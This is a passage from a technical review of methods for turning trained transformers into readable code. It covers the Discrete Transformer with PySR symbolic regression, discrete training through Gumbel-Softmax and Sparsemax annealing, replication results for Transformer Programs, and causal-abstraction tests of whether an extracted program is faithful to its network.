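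They call this procedure hypothesis testing, but it consists of measuring how well a head matches a pattern and accepting a match above some threshold, so a head can pass without always following the pattern. If a head usually read the previous position but sometimes read a different one, the code would contain only the shift. Friedman and colleagues' conversion would keep the exceptions, as it did with the bracket-checking head that followed a different rule at position 3.

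### Heads that match neither pattern

The two patterns cover most of the heads that affect the output in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues describe the few unmatched heads as noise or redundant variables. In the network for `bitwise_and`, which outputs 1 only when both input bits are 1, one unmatched head has a disordered attention pattern. No later component selects this head's output, and the output head doesn't use it, so the extraction can drop it without changing the answer.

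The printed program for this task contains no attention heads because both bits arrive at the same position, so it doesn't need to fetch anything from elsewhere. Its variable names therefore skip from `V1` to `V4`.

Checking whether an unmatched head has any path to the output is a sound way to decide whether it matters. But if an unmatched head did matter, the method would have no code to replace it with. How often this happens depends on the tasks. Many of these tasks need only the last one or two numbers, so a head that shifts the sequence is enough for them.

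Zhang and colleagues extended the method to two more patterns, and they don't claim that the original two are enough for every task. In equality retrieval, a head finds an earlier position whose key equals the query and copies its value, much like the second head in Friedman and colleagues' letters-and-numbers program. In prefix mean, a head averages all the values so far. This fits less easily into the architecture, because the head has to spread its attention evenly over many positions instead of copying from one. The list of patterns can grow, but a person has to think of each new one before the procedure can find it.

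### Fitting formulas with PySR

A sub-MLP with two inputs and one output is much easier to express as a formula. Zhang and colleagues run the network on the validation data, record each sub-MLP's inputs and outputs, and give the pairs to PySR, a symbolic regression tool. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the pairs, choosing both the form of the equation and its constants. Ordinary regression adjusts only the constants in a form fixed beforehand, such as a straight line.

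PySR does this by evolving several populations of candidate formulas through random changes, such as swapping a plus for a times. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023), by the tool's developer, Cranmer, describes a repeated cycle in which the formulas go through a number of mutations, PySR simplifies them algebraically, and a standard optimiser then tunes their constants. PySR simplifies only after several mutations because some good formulas can only be reached through a longer, redundant one.

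Long formulas can fit almost anything, so PySR also penalises complexity. *Generalized Parton Distributions from Symbolic Regression* (2025) explains that PySR adjusts the penalty as it runs to keep about the same number of candidates at each level of complexity. A fixed penalty would leave few long candidates in the population. The user can decide what counts as complex.

The result is a list of formulas. Suppose a sub-MLP turns the input pairs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) into 0, 2, 1 and 3. If each constant, variable and operation counts as one unit of complexity, some of the candidates are:

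| Formula | Complexity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2.5*u*₁ | 3 | 0.375 |
| 2*u*₁ + 0.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 2*u*₁ + *u*₂ | 5 | 0 |

The third formula can be discarded because the fourth is just as short and more accurate. The other three form what *ASP-Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) calls the Pareto frontier, the set of formulas that can't be made more accurate without becoming more complex. The fourth is the easy choice here because it has no error. With a real sub-MLP, the error may keep shrinking as the formula grows, so the choice depends partly on how much complexity the user will accept.

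Zhang and colleagues use PySR, mostly with its default settings, to search for the formula with the smallest error. Extracting a whole program takes between a few minutes and several tens of minutes. They say that two inputs and a narrow hidden layer shrink the search enough for PySR to reliably find exact expressions, such as 2*u*₁ + *u*₂, rather than close approximations. But most formulas in the printed programs contain fitted decimals such as 3.57 and −0.41, and the neat expressions appear only after someone simplifies the whole program.

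This stage also depends on human choices. For nonlinear tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave PySR additional operators such as ReLU. They also left out benchmark tasks whose rules PySR's usual operators can't express, such as recognising palindromes. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean the experiments test the method on tasks that probably have a short formula.

### Assembling the program

The last stage works backwards from the answer. Zhang and colleagues set every output weight below a threshold to zero and keep the variables with nonzero weights. They replace each of these variables with its definition, which is a shift or a window for a head and a PySR formula for a sub-MLP. They then replace any variables in those definitions the same way until only the inputs remain. The program leaves out any variable they don't reach. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, then simplifies the result.

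Pruning can change the answers slightly, and the size of the change depends on the variable as well as the weight. Dropping a weight of 0.005 makes no visible difference if the variable stays between 0 and 1, but if the variable can reach 100, the output may change by 0.5, which is enough to alter a rounded answer.

Each stage can introduce a small error. The pattern match may ignore exceptions, PySR may fit a sub-MLP imperfectly, and pruning removes terms. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their expressions approximate the network closely on the relevant inputs.

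### The parity program by hand

The `parity_last2` task shows the whole process on a small scale. The input is a sequence of bits, and the target at each position is 1 if the current and previous bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The network has one layer with two heads and two sub-MLPs. With the coefficients rounded to two decimals and the setup lines removed, the extracted program is:

```
V1[1:] = V0[:-1]    # head 1: fixed offset 1
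V2[1:] = V0[:-1]    # head 2: fixed offset 1
V3 = ((V1 + -0.41) * ((V0 - 0.41) * 3.57)) + -0.61
output = -0.56 * V3 + 0.17 * V0 + 0.10 * V2 + 0.07 * V1
```

Both heads fetch the previous bit. One sub-MLP produces `V3`, and the other doesn't appear in the program. Let *x* be the current bit and *y* the previous one. Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$V_3 = 3.57xy - 1.46(x + y) - 0.01$$

The output head multiplies this by −0.56, which gives about −2.00*xy* + 0.82(*x* + *y*) + 0.01. It then adds 0.17*x* directly, and 0.10*y* + 0.07*y* = 0.17*y* from the two heads. The total is

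$$\text{output} \approx 0.99(x + y) - 2.00xy + 0.01$$

Running the printed code on the four possible pairs of bits gives the following:

| *x* | *y* | `V3` | Output | Rounded | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.010 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.474 | 0.995 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.474 | 0.995 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.633 | −0.014 | 0 | 0 |

All four answers are right after rounding. The small errors come mostly from printing the coefficients to two decimals, because the error that Zhang and colleagues report for this program is only about one millionth. Rounding the coefficients of the expanded formula once more, to whole numbers, gives their simplified expression:

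$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$$

This is an exact formula for parity on bits. Zhang and colleagues present it as evidence that the method recovers the true identity rather than an approximate fit. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because every function of two bits can be written as *a* + *bx* + *cy* + *dxy*, and the four correct outputs determine the coefficients. Any correct program of this form therefore simplifies to the same expression, whatever the network does inside.

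The formula for `V3` is also tied to the inputs. The sub-MLP receives only four distinct pairs of numbers in this task, so PySR fitted a formula to four points. If the sub-MLP uses ReLUs, its output consists of flat pieces, while a formula with the product *xy* describes a curved surface. The two can agree on the four pairs of bits, but not on all the numbers in between. The simplified formula computes parity only for bits. For 2 and 3, whose sum is odd, it gives −7.

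`V3` also has no obvious meaning. Its values are about 0, −1.5 and 0.6, and the output head has to add the other terms to get the answer. Training determines how the computation is divided among the variables. A reader who sees only the simplified expression won't know that the network first computed this intermediate value.

The program for `maximum_prev2`, the larger of the last two numbers, contains a more general rule. Multiplied out, its printed code is very close to

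$$\max(x, y) = y + \text{ReLU}(x - y)$$

If *x* is larger, the ReLU adds the difference to *y*, and the result is *x*. Otherwise it adds nothing, and the result is *y*. This works for any two numbers, including decimals, whereas a lookup table could only list the maximum for a fixed set of values.

### Programs that read earlier answers

Some tasks ask for a quantity that builds up over the whole sequence, such as a running total. Zhang and colleagues set these up as next-token prediction, so the network produces its answers one at a time and can read the earlier ones. Apart from the setup lines, the program for running totals consists of one head and one sum:

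```
V1[9:] = V0[:-9]
output = 1.00 * V0 + 1.00 * V1
```

The offset of nine makes sense if the ten inputs come first and the totals follow them. The network predicts the sixth total at the position of the fifth, where `V0` is the fifth total and the sixth input is nine places back. Adding them gives the sixth total.

Each step adds one more number to the previous answer, which already contains the sum so far, so the network doesn't have to add up ten numbers. The program is also specific to sequences of ten, the default length Zhang and colleagues used. With twenty inputs, the same rule would need an offset of nineteen, so a person would have to understand the code and edit it before using it on longer sequences.

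The two-layer program for `freebody`, the motion of an object under a series of pushes, reads several earlier answers. The textbook rule adds each push *x* to the object's velocity and then adds the velocity to its position *y*. Written with positions alone, this becomes

$$y_t = 2y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$$

The printed program has seven terms in its output line. Replacing each variable with its definition and collecting terms gives a different rule:

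$$y_t \approx 1.50\,y_{t-1} - 0.50\,y_{t-3} + x_t + 0.50\,x_{t-1}$$

The formula follows from the textbook rule, though it looks wrong. Applying that rule one step earlier gives *y*ₜ₋₁ = 2*y*ₜ₋₂ − *y*ₜ₋₃ + *x*ₜ₋₁. Solving this for *y*ₜ₋₂ and substituting into the textbook rule gives exactly the coefficients 1.5, −0.5, 1 and 0.5. The network uses the position three steps back and the previous push in place of the position two steps back.

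A person would be unlikely to write the rule this way, so the reader learns something about this network from the code that isn't in the task description. Both rules give the same positions for any object that obeys the law of motion, and only the weights show which one the network uses. They would give different results if someone inserted a wrong position among the earlier answers, because one reads *y*ₜ₋₂ and the other reads *y*ₜ₋₃.

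### How many inputs a sub-MLP needs

Limiting each sub-MLP to two inputs makes PySR's search easier but restricts what the network can compute. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of inputs on `parity_last3`, the task of determining whether the last three bits contain an odd number of ones. Networks failed with two inputs per sub-MLP and succeeded with three.

The algebra of the task suggests why. The formula for the parity of three bits is

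$$x + y + z - 2xy - 2xz - 2yz + 4xyz$$

The last term depends on all three bits. If the heads only fetch earlier bits, a one-layer network with two-input sub-MLPs can add up functions of *x* and *y*, *x* and *z*, and *y* and *z*, but no such sum contains *xyz*. A sub-MLP with three inputs can compute the term directly. Two layers of two-input sub-MLPs could in principle also compute it, by first finding the parity of *x* and *y* and then combining it with *z*.

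The limit on inputs therefore has to suit the task. The network can't solve the task if the limit is too low, but a high limit means PySR must search functions of more variables and may return longer formulas. Someone using the method on an unfamiliar problem won't know the right limit in advance, although a failure to train would suggest that it is too low.

### Shortening the programs

Even when the components suit the task, a network may have more of them than it needs. The two heads in the parity program fetch the same bit, and the output head splits its weight between them. `sum_last2` has a similar duplicate, with weights of 1.00 and 0.01. Larger networks produce more duplicates, which lengthen the code without making it more accurate.

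Zhang and colleagues reduced this redundancy with an ℓ1 penalty on the output head. During training, they added to the loss an amount proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the output weights:

$$\text{loss} = \text{squared error} + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

This penalty tends to push unneeded weights to exactly zero, and the extraction then leaves out the corresponding variables. In three comparisons, programs shrank from 78 lines to 22, from 85 to 42 and from 96 to 34, while the extraction error stayed low.

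The ℓ1 penalty and SymPy both produce simpler code. SymPy simplifies the description of a trained network, so the resulting expression may hide duplicate heads and unused detours that are still in the network. The penalty changes the training and produces a different network, in which fewer variables affect the answer, so the shorter program reflects a simpler network.

The programs are far shorter than the 160 to 892 lines that Friedman and colleagues obtained after simplification, but a direct comparison would be unfair because the tasks are different. Most of the Discrete Transformer's tasks can be computed with a short formula over a few numbers, and none involves sorting or reversing a sequence. Part of the difference in length also comes from the notation, since a single line of arithmetic can replace a table with dozens of rows.

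### Combining many positions

Zhang and colleagues say they gave up some expressive power to make the networks readable. Each head fetches one number and each sub-MLP combines a few, so the network has to combine information from many positions layer by layer. They warn that tasks that combine many positions, or pass a state along the sequence, may need more layers for longer sequences.

By a rough count, a position in a network with two heads per layer and fixed offsets can combine at most three inputs after one layer (its own and the two that the heads fetch), nine after two layers, and 27 after three. Adding ten numbers directly would therefore take at least three layers, and adding a thousand would take at least seven. The benchmark networks had one or two layers, but they could produce running totals because each earlier total was available as an input. A task that required only the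 final sum would remove this shortcut.

Ordinary attention heads and Friedman and colleagues' numerical heads don't have this problem, because they can combine the whole sequence in one step. The prefix mean would give the Discrete Transformer a similar ability, but it would break the simple rule that every head copies one number from one place.

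## Training a network to make discrete choices

Transformer Programs and the Discrete Transformer both depend on discrete choices, such as which variable a component reads and which position a head copies. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, can't make such choices directly. It calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

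Suppose a head has a score of 2 for one variable and 1 for another, and reads the variable with the higher score. If the second score rises to 1.01, the head still reads the first variable and the error stays the same. The output jumps when the scores cross but doesn't change before then, so the gradient is zero even if switching to the second variable would remove the error.

### Softening the choice

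During training, the soft model reads a mixture of the two variables instead. Dividing the scores *z* by a temperature τ before the softmax controls how evenly it spreads the weights:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

The table shows the weights for scores of 2 and 1. The slope is the rate at which the first weight grows as its score rises.

| Temperature | First weight | Second weight | Slope |
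|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |

At temperature 3, both variables affect the output, so the gradient indicates which should get more weight. At 0.1, the mixture is almost a hard choice, but the gradient is so small that training can hardly reverse that choice. Temperature annealing starts with a high temperature and lowers it gradually, so that training can shift weight between the variables before the choice becomes hard to reverse.

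### Gumbel-Softmax

With softmax alone, an option that happens to lead early on may keep its lead without the network ever having tried the others properly. Gumbel-Softmax adds a fresh random number *g* to every score at each training step:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp((z_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((z_j + g_j)/\tau)}$$

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which makes each option's chance of having the highest noisy score exactly equal to its softmax weight at temperature 1. With scores of 2 and 1, the first variable has the highest noisy score in 73% of draws and the second in 27%. Dividing the noisy scores by the temperature doesn't change which is highest, so these percentages are the same at every temperature. The temperature only determines how close each draw comes to putting all the weight on one option.

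Friedman and colleagues describe the soft model as a probability distribution over discrete programs, and training minimises the average error of programs drawn from it. The first head in their letters-and-numbers example has 80 billion possible settings, but 106 scores define the distribution (two for each of the three gates and ten for each of the ten predicate rows). They draw one sample per training step and apply the same method to a head's choice of position. They lower the temperature from 3 to 0.01 over 250 epochs (passes through the data), multiplying it by the same factor at each step. It falls below 1 after about 48 epochs and below 0.1 after about 149.

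A low temperature makes each draw put nearly all its weight on one variable, but different draws can still pick different variables. If the scores are still 2 and 1 at the end of training, 27% of draws pick the second variable. Training therefore also has to push the scores apart, and a gap of 5 would reduce that share to 0.7%. The hard model then takes the highest-scoring option for every choice, however small its lead.

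Small uncertainties compound over many choices. A Transformer Program with three layers, eight heads per layer and eight values per variable makes about 260 choices in its gates and predicate rows. If the leading option in each had a probability of 99%, only about 7% of draws would match the hard model in every choice. Many of the differences may be harmless, but good average performance over the draws doesn't guarantee that the hard model performs well.

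### Sparsemax and the blended method

Softmax never gives any option a weight of exactly zero. Sparsemax can, because it returns the point closest to the scaled scores among all sets of non-negative weights that add up to one:

$$\text{sparsemax}(z/\tau) = \arg\min_{p \in \Delta} \lVert p - z/\tau \rVert^2$$

Here Δ stands for those sets of weights. For scores of 2 and 1, Sparsemax gives 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 3, and exactly 1 and 0 at temperature 1. However, an option with zero weight has no gradient, just as in a hard choice, so it can regain weight only if the noise raises its score in a later draw.

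Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, combined the two functions. They argue that Gumbel-Softmax often gets stuck in poor solutions and does too little to eliminate unused options. Their soft model starts with Gumbel-Softmax and moves towards Sparsemax, with the same kind of noise, as the temperature falls:

$$y = (1-\alpha)\,y_{\text{soft}} + \alpha\,y_{\text{sparse}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\tau_1 - \tau}{\tau_1 - \tau_2}$$

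The share of Sparsemax, α, rises from 0 at the higher temperature τ₁ to 1 at the lower temperature τ₂. (Anyone reimplementing the method should note that the paper's appendix prints these two limits the wrong way round.)

The Discrete Transformer uses the same blend, with its starting temperature of 10 as τ₁ and its final temperature of 0.1 as τ₂. Most of the change happens in the first half of training, because the temperature falls by a constant factor and reaches 1 at the halfway point, when α is already 0.91. Without noise, scores of 2 and 1 would then give weights of about 0.98 and 0.02.

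### Changes to attention

Lai-Dang and colleagues also changed both kinds of attention head. A categorical head in the original design matches each query value with one key value. The adaptive version adds a second attention pattern, based on a learned score for every pair of query and key, and mixes the two:

$$A = g\,A_{\text{cat}} + (1-g)\,A_{\text{score}}$$

A small network sets the gate *g* from the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Here the two distributions are the categorical pattern and a reference that starts uniform and moves towards the head's current top choice as the temperature falls. Lai-Dang and colleagues interpret a large divergence as uncertainty, and the gate is then supposed to rely more on the scores.

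By the end of training, the reference is almost entirely the head's own top choice. If the head puts nearly all its weight on that choice, the divergence is close to zero on every input, and the gate hardly varies. Whether the scores still matter then depends on the value at which the gate has settled. The paper's sample programs contain predicate functions but no gates or scores, and Lai-Dang and colleagues describe the extraction as essentially unchanged. If the gate still gave the scores some weight, this code would omit part of the network's computation. The paper's main results cover accuracy and program length, which can't rule this out.

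The adaptive version also changes the numerical heads. In the original, a counting head adds 1 for every match. The adaptive version adds a position-dependent number to each 1, so the total depends on where the matches are as well as how many there are. With eight positions, a count can take nine values, but a sum in which every position contributes a different amount can take up to 256. An MLP that reads the sum would still have a finite table, but a much longer one.

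### Results of the adaptive version

Lai-Dang and colleagues trained their own Transformer Programs for comparison. The table also includes the accuracies Friedman and colleagues originally reported. All accuracies are percentages.

| Task | Original report | Rerun | Adaptive | Lines, rerun | Lines, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and numbers | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 107 | 101 |
| Reverse | 99.79 | 99.74 | 99.99 | 859 | 779 |
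| Histogram | 100.0 | 99.94 | 99.95 | 199 | 189 |
| Double histogram | 98.40 | 66.78 | 91.81 | 586 | 513 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 99.98 | 99.86 | 945 | 895 |
| Most-frequent | 75.69 | 76.44 | 80.80 | 1,334 | 894 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.30 | 99.69 | 99.93 | 1,297 | 1,086 |
| Dyck-2 | 99.09 | 97.98 | 98.14 | 1,316 | 1,065 |

The largest gain, 25 points on double histograms, is measured against a rerun of the Transformer Program that scored poorly. In the original report, the Transformer Program scored higher on this task than the adaptive network. Lai-Dang and colleagues list 10,000 training examples against the original 16,000, which may explain some of the rerun's low score. Chance may explain more, because Lee and colleagues found that the share of completely correct answers on this task ranged from 32.0% to 97.5% across five random starts. On most-frequent, the adaptive network beat both the rerun and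 the original result by more than four points. On the other six tasks, it was within 0.3 points of the rerun.

The programs became shorter on all eight tasks, although Lai-Dang and colleagues count active rules and operations as lines, so their figures can't be compared directly with the line counts in the original report. Shorter code also isn't necessarily more meaningful. One head in the adaptive double-histogram program matches positions 0, 3 and 4 to position 7, and positions 1, 2 and 5 to position 6. This takes fewer branches than the corresponding rule in the rerun, but each token's answer depends only on how often the tokens occur, so the task gives no reason to group the positions this way.

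To separate the effects of the three changes, Lai-Dang and colleagues switched them on and off on the most-frequent task:

| Changes used | Accuracy (%) | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.44 | 1,334 |
| Blend only | 73.61 | 920 |
| Mixed attention only | 77.34 | 896 |
| Position-aware counting only | 76.26 | 1,028 |
| Both attention changes, no blend | 78.62 | 938 |
| All three | 80.80 | 894 |

The blend alone shortened the program by almost a third but reduced accuracy by nearly three points. It helped only when combined with the mixed attention. These are small differences on one task, and random variation could account for some of them. According to the appendix, using Sparsemax throughout training lowers accuracy, but the experiment it cites includes no such run.

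The adaptive networks did better on larger problems, but their accuracy still dropped sharply. On reversal, it fell from 99.99% to 83.11% when the maximum length doubled to 16, and to 59.35% when the vocabulary doubled as well. On real text, the adaptive networks did slightly worse than the rerun Transformer Programs on four of five tasks. Their code was again shorter, especially for question classification, where it had 827 lines instead of 5,520 and was 83.6% accurate instead of 84.2%.

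### A reimplementation with lower scores

Lee and colleagues tried the adaptive method on the most-frequent task, which they call frequency ranking, and got the opposite result. Across five random starts, its mean token accuracy was 64.98%, compared with 81.78% for ordinary Transformer Programs of the same size. The best adaptive run reached 68.91%, well below the worst ordinary run at 80.90%, so unlucky random starts probably don't explain the gap.

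Their implementation included the blend and both attention changes, and it also modified the categorical and numerical embeddings. The experiment therefore can't show which change caused the failure or whether the original code would have failed the same way, but it does show that the published improvement is fragile.

Lee and colleagues also tried raising and lowering the temperature in three cycles, which gave a mean of only 55.38% on the same task, though the data also differed. On addition, they trained for longer on more data and added entropy regularisation, which usually means penalising undecided choices. Mean token accuracy rose from 91.61% to 93.03%, but two of the five runs got worse.

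### The cost of hardening

As the temperature falls, the inputs to later components change. A component that has learned to work with a mixture of variables may fail when it receives only one. Lee and colleagues tracked this effect in addition with one- and two-digit numbers, using sequence accuracy, which counts an answer only if every part of it is right.

After 71 of 500 epochs, one soft model had a sequence accuracy of 90.50%. The program extracted from it at that point got all the answer digits right in only 14.16% of 5,000 examples. The slight difference in scoring can't explain the drop, because the program had the easier test. Its score counted only the answer digits, while the soft model also had to produce the correct filler symbols after them.

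However, the checkpoint came early in the annealing. If the temperature followed Lee and colleagues' default schedule, stretched over 500 epochs, it was still about 1.3. At that temperature, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of roughly 0.68 and 0.32, and hardening such a mixture changes it a lot. The 14.16% is therefore the result of stopping at the best soft model and hardening it immediately. The run that continued to the end finished at 56.12%, far better but still 34 points below the soft peak. Another run in the same study finished at 69.60% without having the highest peak, so soft accuracy was also a poor guide to which run would produce the best discrete network.

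Double histograms gave a similar result. Lee and colleagues trained five networks on data with more varied counts. All five soft models passed 99.89% sequence accuracy at some point, but the final programs scored 32.01%, 77.28%, 92.10%, 96.90% and 100.00%.

Lee and colleagues note that their improved score for frequency ranking also comes from a soft model, so it doesn't measure how well the Python code performs.

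### When the choices settle

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang and colleagues tracked two quantities during the training of the Discrete Transformer. Structural agreement is the share of reading choices whose top option at epoch *e* is the same as at the final epoch *E*. With *R* choices, each with weights *p*, it is

$$\mathcal{A}(e) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max p_r^{(e)} = \arg\max p_r^{(E)}\right]$$

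The other quantity is the gap between the errors of the hard and soft models:

$$\Delta(e) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}}(e) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}(e)$$

The soft model's error fell first, and the gap closed slightly later, at about the time structural agreement approached 1. The delay was clearest on the two harder tasks, `freebody` and `spring`, which both involve the motion of an object. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network learns the function with mixtures before it settles on a discrete structure.

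Structural agreement is weak evidence for this, because it compares each epoch with the last and so reaches 1 once the network settles, even on bad choices. It also leaves out the attention heads' choices of position. The gap is more informative, since it would remain if hardening ruined the network. But Zhang and colleagues show it for only five tasks, and the extracted programs solve all five. A task on which the method fails would be a better test of whether the gap always closes.

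Slower annealing helped on `spring`. Zhang and colleagues used a network with four layers, each with four heads and four sub-MLPs, which is much larger than the task requires. They suggest that spare components compete to do the same job and need time to settle.

| Epochs of annealing | Mean squared error in training |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.00369 |
| 50 | 0.00000235 |
| 100 | 0.000000394 |

The first doubling of the schedule reduced the error by a factor of about 1,600, and the second by a factor of about six. A longer schedule also gives the network more training, so slower cooling may not explain all of the improvement. Slower cooling also doesn't solve the problem in every case, since Lee and colleagues' addition network lost 34 points over a run of 500 epochs.

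### Is training the obstacle, or expressive power?

Friedman and colleagues viewed training as the main obstacle. They examined this with the task of reversing sequences of up to 16 tokens, which a handwritten program with two heads and one MLP solves perfectly. The first head finds the end marker, which gives the length of the sequence. The MLP subtracts the current position from the length, and the second head copies the token at the resulting position.

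They set some parts of this solution by hand at the start and left the rest to training. The MLP's internal weights and the final classifier always started with random values.

| Further parts that started at random | Token accuracy in three runs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| What the MLP reads | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| What head 1 reads | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| Head 1's matching rule | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
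| What head 2 reads | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |
| Head 2's matching rule | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |
| All of them | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |

The first row shows that these networks can express the solution and that training can usually complete it. In the row for what head 2 reads, the networks started with nearly everything in place but did worse than networks that started from nothing. This is probably because the parts are useful only together, so a small step towards the right choice in one of them brings little improvement. One run with a random rule for head 1 reached 99.1%, so Friedman and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they say that a single random attention component is enough to prevent the correct solution.

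Lee and colleagues' five double-histogram networks also suggest that the difficulty lies in training. They had the same architecture and training recipe and differed only in their random starts. The components were sufficient for the task, since one network ended with a program that got every test answer right, yet another ended with a program that got two-thirds wrong.

The answer is less clear for other tasks. Lee and colleagues' handwritten bracket checkers needed six layers, more than any network in their main experiments had. They then trained five six-layer networks on each bracket task. On Dyck-1, all five did worse than the best four-layer network. On Dyck-2, the best of the five raised the previous best score only from 95.75% to 96.50%. So a lack of layers can't be the whole explanation, although a network also needs suitable MLP inputs and enough values per variable to hold the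 handwritten solution.

Expressive power may matter more on most-frequent, the task with the worst results in the original report. Lee and colleagues' reference program counts each token, finds where it first occurs, and looks up the answer in a table whose size grows roughly as the sequence length to the power of the vocabulary size. With a length and vocabulary of 8, the table has about 17 million entries, while a two-input MLP in Friedman and colleagues' networks has 64. A smaller solution may exist, and Lee and colleagues don't claim theirs is the most efficient, but their program doesn't show that the trained networks could solve the task.

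On the Discrete Transformer's simplest tasks, success depended on which components the network had. On `spring`, one-layer networks failed from all three random starts with one head and succeeded from all three with two. On `parity_last2`, networks without a sub-MLP always failed, but one head and one sub-MLP were enough. Each of these tasks combines only two or three numbers, so training has far fewer choices to coordinate than in sorting or reversing a sequence.

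## What it means for a program to be faithful to a network

Code extracted from a hard model can be faithful to the network in weaker or stronger senses. The table lists four claims, and each one includes the claims above it.

| Claim | What has to agree | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled agreement | Outputs on a sample of inputs | Run both on the sample and count the matches |
| Domain agreement | Outputs on every input in a stated domain | Run both on every input, or prove that they agree |
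| Matching values | Intermediate values as well | Record the values in both and compare them |
| Matching responses | Outputs after someone changes an intermediate value | Make the same change in both and compare the outputs |

Matching values and matching responses both require a mapping that pairs each variable in the program with a place in the network, such as a column of the residual stream. In an ordinary network, researchers have to find this mapping, and whether the program passes can depend on which one they choose.

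### Agreement on outputs

Match accuracy measures how often a program and a network agree on a sample of inputs. Huang and colleagues set a threshold of 90% for it on ordinary transformers. Comparing the accuracy scores of the program and the network is not a substitute, because two systems that each answer 95% of inputs correctly can make different mistakes and so disagree on as many as 10% of inputs.

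A perfect match on a sample doesn't establish agreement on the whole domain. Suppose a network returns the largest of eight digits between 0 and 7, except that it returns 0 when all eight digits are 7. A program that always returns the largest digit disagrees with this network on one input out of 8⁸, or about 16.8 million. A random sample of 2,000 inputs would miss that input 99.99% of the time. If 2,000 random inputs produce no mismatch, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate of disagreement is below about 0.15%, which would allow up to about 25,000 mismatches in this domain.

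A computer can check all 16.8 million inputs, but there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ sequences of 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 16, which is too many to check. Showing domain agreement then requires a proof, such as the component-by-component argument for the hard model of a Transformer Program.

### Agreement on intermediate values

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain their method with the sum of three digits. A person might first add *x* and *y*, then add *z* to the result:

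```
a = x + y
output = a + z
```

A network that adds *y* and *z* first and keeps *x* separately agrees with the program on all 1,000 inputs, so it passes the test for domain agreement. But it never holds the program's intermediate value, *a*. On the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2), the network holds the same two numbers, 1 and 5, while *a* is 3 in the first case and 4 in the second, so no mapping can recover *a* from the network's numbers.

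The opposite problem occurs when a network holds the right values but doesn't use them. Geiger and colleagues construct a network that computes three intermediate numbers, *x* + *y*, *z*, and *x* + *y* + *z*, but its output copies only *x* + *y* + *z*. The program passes the test for matching values because the network contains the correct *x* + *y* and *z* on every input, even though erasing both would not change any of its outputs.

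### Interchange interventions

Geiger and colleagues detect unused values like these with an interchange intervention, which replaces an intermediate value from one run with the corresponding value from another. For example, the program computes *a* = 9 on (4, 5, 6). If a tester runs it on (1, 2, 3) and overwrites *a* with 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. The tester then makes the same swap in the network, at the place that supposedly holds *a*.

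| Network | Numbers held for (1, 2, 3) | Place paired with *a* | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds *x* and *y* first | 3 and 3 | *x* + *y* | 12 |
| Holds *x* + *y* but ignores it | 3, 6 and 3 | *x* + *y* | 6 |
| Adds *y* and *z* first | 1 and 5 | *y* + *z* | 12 |

The network that ignores *x* + *y* fails, as it should. But the network that adds *y* and *z* first passes, although its mapping is wrong. On (4, 5, 6) it holds *y* + *z* = 11, and 1 + 11 is also 12. The results match by coincidence, because *x* and *z* both rise by 3 between the two inputs. If the new value comes from (4, 5, 0) instead, the program still gives 12 but this network gives 6.

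One swap is therefore weak evidence, and the full test covers every pair of inputs. If *C* is the program, *N* the network and *L* the place paired with *a*, the condition is

$$C_{a \leftarrow s}(b) = N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) \quad \text{for all inputs } b \text{ and } s$$

where *b* is the input being run and *s* is the input that supplies the new value. For three digits, this means a million ordered pairs.

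If the condition holds for every intermediate variable, and the variables' places in the network don't overlap, Geiger and colleagues call the program a constructive abstraction of the network. This is one form of causal abstraction, in which a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. The program can leave out most of the network's detail, but changing one of its variables must have the same effect as the corresponding change in the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same idea to train a network to respond to swaps as a chosen causal model would.

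The new value always comes from a real run because an arbitrary value might put the network in a state it would never otherwise enter. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests this restriction may be more natural for neural networks. A swap can still combine two values that never otherwise occur together. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also defines recursive swaps, which take the new value from a run that was itself altered.

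Real networks rarely pass on every pair. Geiger and colleagues tested BERT, a pre-trained language model, on a task that requires judging how two sentences are logically related. The sentences contained several words like "every" and "no". The reference program solves the task through a tree of comparisons between phrases. After further training, BERT answered 88.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 46% for a recurrent network.

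For each step in the tree, Geiger and colleagues ran a swap for every ordered pair from 1,000 questions that the network had answered correctly. They looked for the largest group of questions in which every swap gave the result the program predicted. At least one swap in the group had to change the program's answer, because a swap with no effect is an easy test. BERT had sizeable groups for almost every step, while the recurrent network's were much smaller. The tree therefore describes only part of BERT's behaviour on the task.

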